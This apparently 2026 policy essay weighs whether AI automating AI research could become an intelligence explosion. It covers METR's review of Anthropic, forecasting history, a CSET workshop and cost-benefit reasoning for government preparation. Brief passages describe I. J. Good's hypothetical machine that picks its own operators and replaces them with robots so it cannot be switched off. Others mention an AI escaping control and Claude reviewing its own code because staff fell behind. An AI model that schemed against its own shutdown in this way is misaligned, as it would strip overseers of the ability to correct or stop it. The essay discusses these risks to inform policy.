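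In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's figures that it already had.

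Cotra's reading is reasonable but not certain. The policy uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, while METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's progress was slow during that period, it could later double METR's baseline rate without meeting the policy's test. An indicator of 1.97 is also effectively the same as 2 when the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, yet a company can use the difference to report that it is below its threshold.

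### Where AI researchers still fall short

Most of this evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested something closer to a researcher's whole job by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors graded the agents' results on the six-point scale that AI conferences use, and gave one a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

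Both reviewers found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, saw no new contribution and thought the writing was very hard to follow. One paper was about whether signals inside a certain kind of neural network could be useful. The agent tried a few, found they didn't work, and concluded that no useful signals existed. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "highly non-scientific". The other reviewer, David Africa, thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results.

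People surveyed about the experiment had given the agents a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance. If that chance applied to each paper separately, both would fail about half the time, so the two rejections should not change anyone's mind much. The reasons for failure are more informative than the scores because they concern judgment rather than programming.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a coding agent chose its own topics and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as good enough, or nearly good enough, for a conference workshop, but not for the main program. They also rated the papers' novelty low. Nobody had checked whether the AI reviewers' standards matched those of human reviewers, who might well have been harsher.

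Anthropic's own results are more encouraging about judgment, at least when people set the goal. In April, it had a group of Claude agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

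Anthropic also selected 129 moments from real research sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, judged the model's suggestion better than the person's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. In 127 other cases, where the person had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

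This improvement is also becoming harder to track from outside. METR said Mythos Preview could do tasks that take a person "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports METR's latest tests of public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Once models pass nearly every task in a test, their scores stop rising even if the models keep getting better. The tests could therefore hide further acceleration when governments would most want to see it.

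### From a doubling to a self-sustaining loop

Research can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. If AI saved every researcher the same amount of time each year, however good the models became, progress would speed up once and then slow down as the easy discoveries ran out. To keep up the new speed without more people or chips, AI has to help more and more. A doubling that has lasted for a year is therefore some evidence that AI's help has been growing and that the feedback loop is real.

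This is not evidence that the loop can sustain itself. Anthropic was also hiring people and adding chips during that year. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute was still growing, and a software intelligence explosion would have to continue without that growth. In the growth models, an r slightly below 1 can also look much like an explosion at first.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated a threshold of a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch index, which allows a rough check. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the starting level, so it would require a ninefold gain, which Cotra's guess of a tenfold gain would just exceed. But Anthropic's internal models have since improved, and for a model 20 points above the starting level, research would have to be about 16 times as productive. These figures put the loop somewhere near the threshold,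 but the errors are too large to tell which side it is on.

Bottlenecks could also stop the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. By June, Anthropic had already hit one bottleneck. Its staff could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so the company had Claude review the code too.

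Some forecasters nevertheless changed their predictions substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now expect that AI will probably become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would rather keep it than the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down.

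Several methods gave answers mostly between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. All of them extend recent trends at a single company, and several start from METR's estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true acceleration was a factor of 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution was a speedup of only about 1.24.

A second assessment by the same method would be more informative than further extrapolation from the first. Lifland and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which AI's contribution was 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If it was still about 1.7 in May 2027, despite much better models, the loop would probably be running into diminishing returns. If it had reached 3, with staff and chips growing no faster than before, an intelligence explosion would be much more likely.

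## Whether to act before the evidence is in

Further measurements may show whether AI research can keep speeding itself up, but governments have to choose policies before the results arrive. Until then, officials can at least check how accurate some older forecasts of superhuman machines were.

### Dated predictions

In 1965, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" sets no fixed date by which it can be proved wrong. When friends later asked whether the singularity was on schedule, Vinge (2010) kept the same dates.

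In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil said that AI would pass the Turing test by 2029, and probably sooner, by convincing judges in a written conversation that it is human. He was also "sticking with" 2045 for the singularity. According to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he expects people to have fully merged with AI by then and become a million times more intelligent.

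| Forecast | Date given | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Failed |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open, with four years left |
| Kurzweil: AI passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: people merge with AI | 2045 | Open |

People may disagree about whether a machine has passed the Turing test by the forecast date, because the test has no single set of rules. Fooling someone for five minutes is much easier than passing the two-hour interviews that Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on for a $20,000 bet in 2002.

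One failed forecast is weak evidence about Good's judgment. Someone who correctly judges events to be 60% likely will still see four in ten of them fail to happen. Each year without superhuman intelligence counts against Vinge's forecast. Suppose that in 1993 an official gave him a 50% chance of being right and thought every year from 2005 to 2030 equally likely. Twenty-two of those 26 years have passed without superhuman intelligence, so on that evidence alone the 50% should have fallen to about 13%. But the official also has other evidence, including the progress of 2026, which raises the probability.

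The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always predicted to be 20 years away. The comparison is unfair to Vinge and Kurzweil, who kept their dates fixed. Kurzweil's date of 2045 was 40 years away when he published it and is now 19 years away.

Forecasters have also been too cautious. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* forecasters. Both sides agreed that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to "independently discover new science". AI solved a Millennium Prize problem within a year, so if mathematics counts as science, that forecast was wrong.

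Short-term accuracy may not show who is the better long-term forecaster. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups disagree mostly about what happens once AI takes over AI research, so their accuracy before then can't show which group is right.

### Vinge's signs of failure

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, also gave three signs that no singularity is coming: large software projects fail, demand for hardware falls behind Moore's Law, and software is too poor to support radical hardware research. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, called the result an "Age of Failed Dreams". In this scenario, nobody can make use of faster chips, so manufacturers stop improving them even though further improvement is physically possible.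 Entertainment gets very good, databases become enormous but nobody has the software to exploit them, and in 2040 elderly enthusiasts still ask where the singularity is.

The failure of large software projects is weak evidence of which of Vinge's futures is coming, because such projects would probably fail in any of them. The FBI abandoned a case-management system in 2005 after spending about $170 million, and the British government gave up on a national health records program in 2011 after spending billions of pounds, but large software projects had already been failing for decades.

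The other signs have not appeared. Manufacturers cannot supply as many advanced chips as AI companies want. Developers now use enormous collections of text to train language models. Vinge also expected that, without a singularity, writing software would remain a job for human engineers, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. In 1993 he said that hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stop rising around 2005, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip and performance kept improving.

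This is good evidence against the failure Vinge imagined, in which people never work out how to write the software. It is much weaker evidence against a possibility he didn't discuss, in which a software loop starts and then fades for lack of chips or experiments.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, advised an audience of computing professionals not to trust any "single grand projection". They should work out several credible futures, watch for symptoms of each, and perhaps try to prevent the bad ones. He offered four:

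| Future | What happens | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Machines Stop | Civilization suddenly loses its computers, perhaps because so many depend on identical chips | No collapse, but people depend on chips even more |
| Legacy Software Forever | Hardware levels off, and programmers spend their time digging through old code | Plenty of old code, but hardware is still improving |
| The Technological Singularity | Hardware improves for long enough to create superhuman successors | Not yet, but AI increasingly helps to build AI |
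| Ubiquitous Law Enforcement | Governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere | Much of the technology exists, and some governments use it heavily |

A plan to prevent one of these futures could bring another closer, as a treaty with intrusive inspections might do for ubiquitous law enforcement.

### The CSET workshop

In July 2025, CSET held a private day-and-a-half workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. The participants came from frontier AI companies, government, universities and nonprofit groups. They included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, Kapoor, Stephanie Ballard of Microsoft, and Kathleen Fisher, who had run an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Larsen, Kapoor and another participant spent the workshop looking for a near-term prediction on which the two camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised when they couldn't find one.

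Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, published the findings in January. They describe four ways in which automation could go:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over the research, but its discoveries are too small to keep progress compounding.
- **Amdahl's law.** Some tasks resist automation and hold up everything else. The name comes from a rule in computing about the slowest part of a system.
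- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be fast, but researchers keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI can't yet do.

Suppose a company reports that AI's share of its research tasks has risen from 20% to 60%. Someone who expects an explosion will see a company on its way to 100%. Someone who expects Amdahl's law to limit progress will say that AI has done the easy 60%. Someone who thinks the set of research tasks keeps growing will say that the company's list is out of date, because its researchers have moved on to other work. Failures are also ambiguous. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, skeptics could blame a lack of general intelligence, while others could blame clumsy software tools that someone would soon fix.

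Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute, and that it may be hard to detect an explosion in advance or to rule one out. Participants nevertheless broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and that governments should start preparing. They also wanted better data. These are the indicators that Toner and colleagues marked as especially valuable:

| Where to look | Easier to collect now | Harder to collect |
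|---|---|---|
| General abilities | How long a task AI can complete | Success at vague, "messy" tasks, and learning new skills on the job |
| Inside AI companies | How fast AI research is progressing, and what researchers say about AI's help | How large and difficult the tasks are that staff hand over to AI |

Other indicators on the list might separate the four stories better. If researchers keep taking on new kinds of work, the expanding pie story becomes more plausible. If a company gives more of its chips to experiments that AI designed, its managers probably trust AI's judgment as well as the code it writes.

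Toner and colleagues also arrange research skills on a ladder, from engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and proposing ideas, to setting strategy at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warn that evidence about the highest might appear only shortly before full automation. They suggest instead watching how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since supplied some of the information in the table's last row, though Anthropic redacted much of it.

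Participants also disagreed about how quickly an intelligence explosion inside a company would affect everyone else. If AI needed new data or slow experiments to master other fields, governments would have some time to respond.

### A worked decision

Suppose that an intelligence explosion would cause society 100 units of loss, and that a preparation costing 1 unit would prevent 20 of them. The expected benefit of preparing is 20 units multiplied by the probability of an explosion, which exceeds the cost when that probability is above 5%.

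In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on other questions, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed for at least two years before 2029. The median answer was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters. If a tripling is the explosion that officials fear, the preparation is worthwhile by either estimate, since it would save an average of 4 units by the specialists' and 1.6 by the superforecasters'.

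The groups were much further apart on extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The specialists' medians were over 18% for all four events in the survey, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. If the loss comes only with such an event, the superforecasters would expect the preparation to save less than 0.1 units and would decide against it. So officials have to decide what loss they are preparing for before they ask how likely it is.

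The superforecasters doubted the extreme events partly because they expected people to intervene. Officials can't use that part of the estimate as a reason to do nothing, since it assumes somebody will act. The sample was tiny, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

Many measures cost more than their budget, because they have side effects. These examples use invented numbers:

| Side effect of the measure | Added cost | Pays when the chance of an explosion is above |
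|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| A 2% chance that officials abuse their new power, at a cost of 100 | 2 | 15% |
| A delay to benefits worth 3 | 3 | 20% |
| A faster race, which adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an explosion | 4 | 25% |
| All three | 9 | 50% |

The race does a lot of harm because preparation averts only 20 of the 100 units of loss. Each extra percentage point of risk therefore adds 0.8 units of expected loss, even in a country that has prepared.

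Officials would make the same decision about a measure without side effects whether they believed the specialists' 20% or the superforecasters' 8%, but their decision about the measure that risks an abuse of power would depend on which estimate they believed. If that measure were justified only at a probability of 25% or more, neither group would support it, even though both take the possibility of an explosion seriously. Much of the policy argument is therefore about side effects, and better forecasts would not settle it.

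### The case against acting early

Legislators have limited time, and working on a hypothetical intelligence explosion leaves them less of it for fraud, biased hiring software and workers who have already lost their jobs. But some rules would help with both present and future problems. A law that makes companies report serious incidents would be useful if an AI leaked medical records this year, and also if one escaped control in 2030. Other proposals, such as rules for dividing up the resources of space, would do nothing for people whom AI is harming now.

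Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. Days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized military force against those responsible. Presidents were still relying on that law more than twenty years later, including against groups that had not existed in 2001. A government that could halt AI research in an emergency might be just as slow to declare the emergency over. An expiry date would at least force lawmakers to vote on keeping the powers, though they could keep renewing them, as Congress did with several surveillance powers from 2001 before letting them lapse in 2020. Requiring a court or an independent panel to confirm that an emergency existed would be safer still.

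The most serious objection is that talk of an intelligence explosion could bring one about. According to an essay from the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, the prospect of a singularity changes how people behave, whether or not it ever happens. People start to treat haste as a virtue and praise recklessness as "swift and decisive action". The worry is at least sixty years old. A timeline by the blogger lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that nations would have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by those that already had. Vinge later listed the climax of an arms race among the ways a sudden takeoff might begin.

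AI companies are already racing, and governments could not end the race by keeping quiet, but what they say can make it better or worse. A president who announces that the winner will take everything gives rivals a reason to hurry. Warning instead that the winner may be unable to control what it builds gives them more reason to negotiate.

### The case against waiting

Good made the basic argument for early action more than fifty years ago. Even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, he wrote, the consequences would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

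He also explained why officials should not count on being able to switch off a dangerous machine later. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. Today, the more likely obstacle seems to be that hospitals, banks and the army may already depend on a system by the time officials want to switch it off.

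The proof could also arrive too late to act on. A company might keep an intelligence explosion secret, and even with good data, outsiders might need more than a year to tell it from a slowdown. At the extreme, Vinge imagined a "hard takeoff" that might last less than 100 hours and give no more warning than an avalanche. Legislatures can't write a law that fast, so only measures already in place could help.

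Vinge thought that most people have a "treacherous psychological blindspot" that lets them happily ignore a catastrophic risk when nobody can put a number on it and the rewards keep growing. He was talking about society's dependence on computer chips, but AI fits the description at least as well.

The argument against waiting was as strong in 1970 as it is now, but a government that had restricted computer research then would have given up more than half a century of benefits without preventing an explosion. Good's forecast was wrong, but his proposal for an association and ten years of discussion still looks sensible because it would have cost very little. His reasoning justifies inexpensive preparation at almost any time. Restrictions that sacrifice large benefits need some sign that the danger is closer than it used to be, and METR's evidence that Anthropic's research has sped up is the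 kind of sign that nobody had in 1970.

### Policies that need no agreement on the forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction, and a prescription for how to treat it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that within two to ten years a self-improvement loop will make their calculations about AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor think a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Governments don't need one, because people who reject each other's predictions can still agree on what to do.

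In the joint article in Asterisk, both camps agree that developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test systems during and after training, and governments should hire people who understand AI. They want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside safety researchers. They would keep current AI from controlling nuclear weapons or data centers. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt there will be one, but they accept that very rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

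A disclosure requirement is hard to design. Some workshop participants with government experience told CSET that companies already share a good deal informally. A strict legal duty to share information might put company lawyers in charge of what officials hear, or fix in law questions that soon go out of date. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could give sensitive details to the government in private and a more general account to the public. They also point out that most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, so an engineer who reports something alarming but legal may have no protection.

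A threshold lets governments agree on a burdensome measure without agreeing on whether they will ever need it. For example, a law could require outside approval for further training once AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Someone who thinks this will never happen should expect the law to impose almost no burden. In METR's survey, AI reaching that threshold would have raised the superforecasters' median probability of a tripling of progress from 8% to 18%, close to the specialists' 20.5%. High scores on day-long research tasks would have changed few forecasts, because many forecasters already expected them.

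A threshold is useful only if AI crosses it early enough to leave time to act. Suppose that the chance of an explosion is 10%, and that a restriction causes a loss of 4 units but prevents a loss of 20 if an explosion is coming. Imposing it now would lose 2 units on average. Suppose instead that monitoring causes a loss of 0.2 units, gives timely warning of 80% of explosions, and raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases where none is coming. Imposing the restriction only after an alarm would gain about 0.7 units on average. If the warning came in time for only 30% of explosions, this plan would lose slightly more than it saved.

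Companies also have reasons to stay just below a threshold, or to report that they have. An inspector should therefore do the measuring, and the law should specify in advance what happens when the result is too close to the threshold to be conclusive.

Other policies make sense only under a particular forecast. A national project to reach superintelligence first and a permanent ban on large training runs are both pointless if AI will spread slowly through the economy. The case for controls on advanced chips depends partly on the forecast. The controls could slow a rival's military use of AI under any forecast, but Toner and colleagues expect chips to matter far more if AI comes to do most AI research, because the countries with the most chips could then run the most automated researchers.

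Governments can prepare for a measure before they agree to use it. A legislature could hire inspectors now and decide who may order a pause and how long it may last. If an intelligence explosion never came, the country would have paid for inspectors and passed a law it didn't use.
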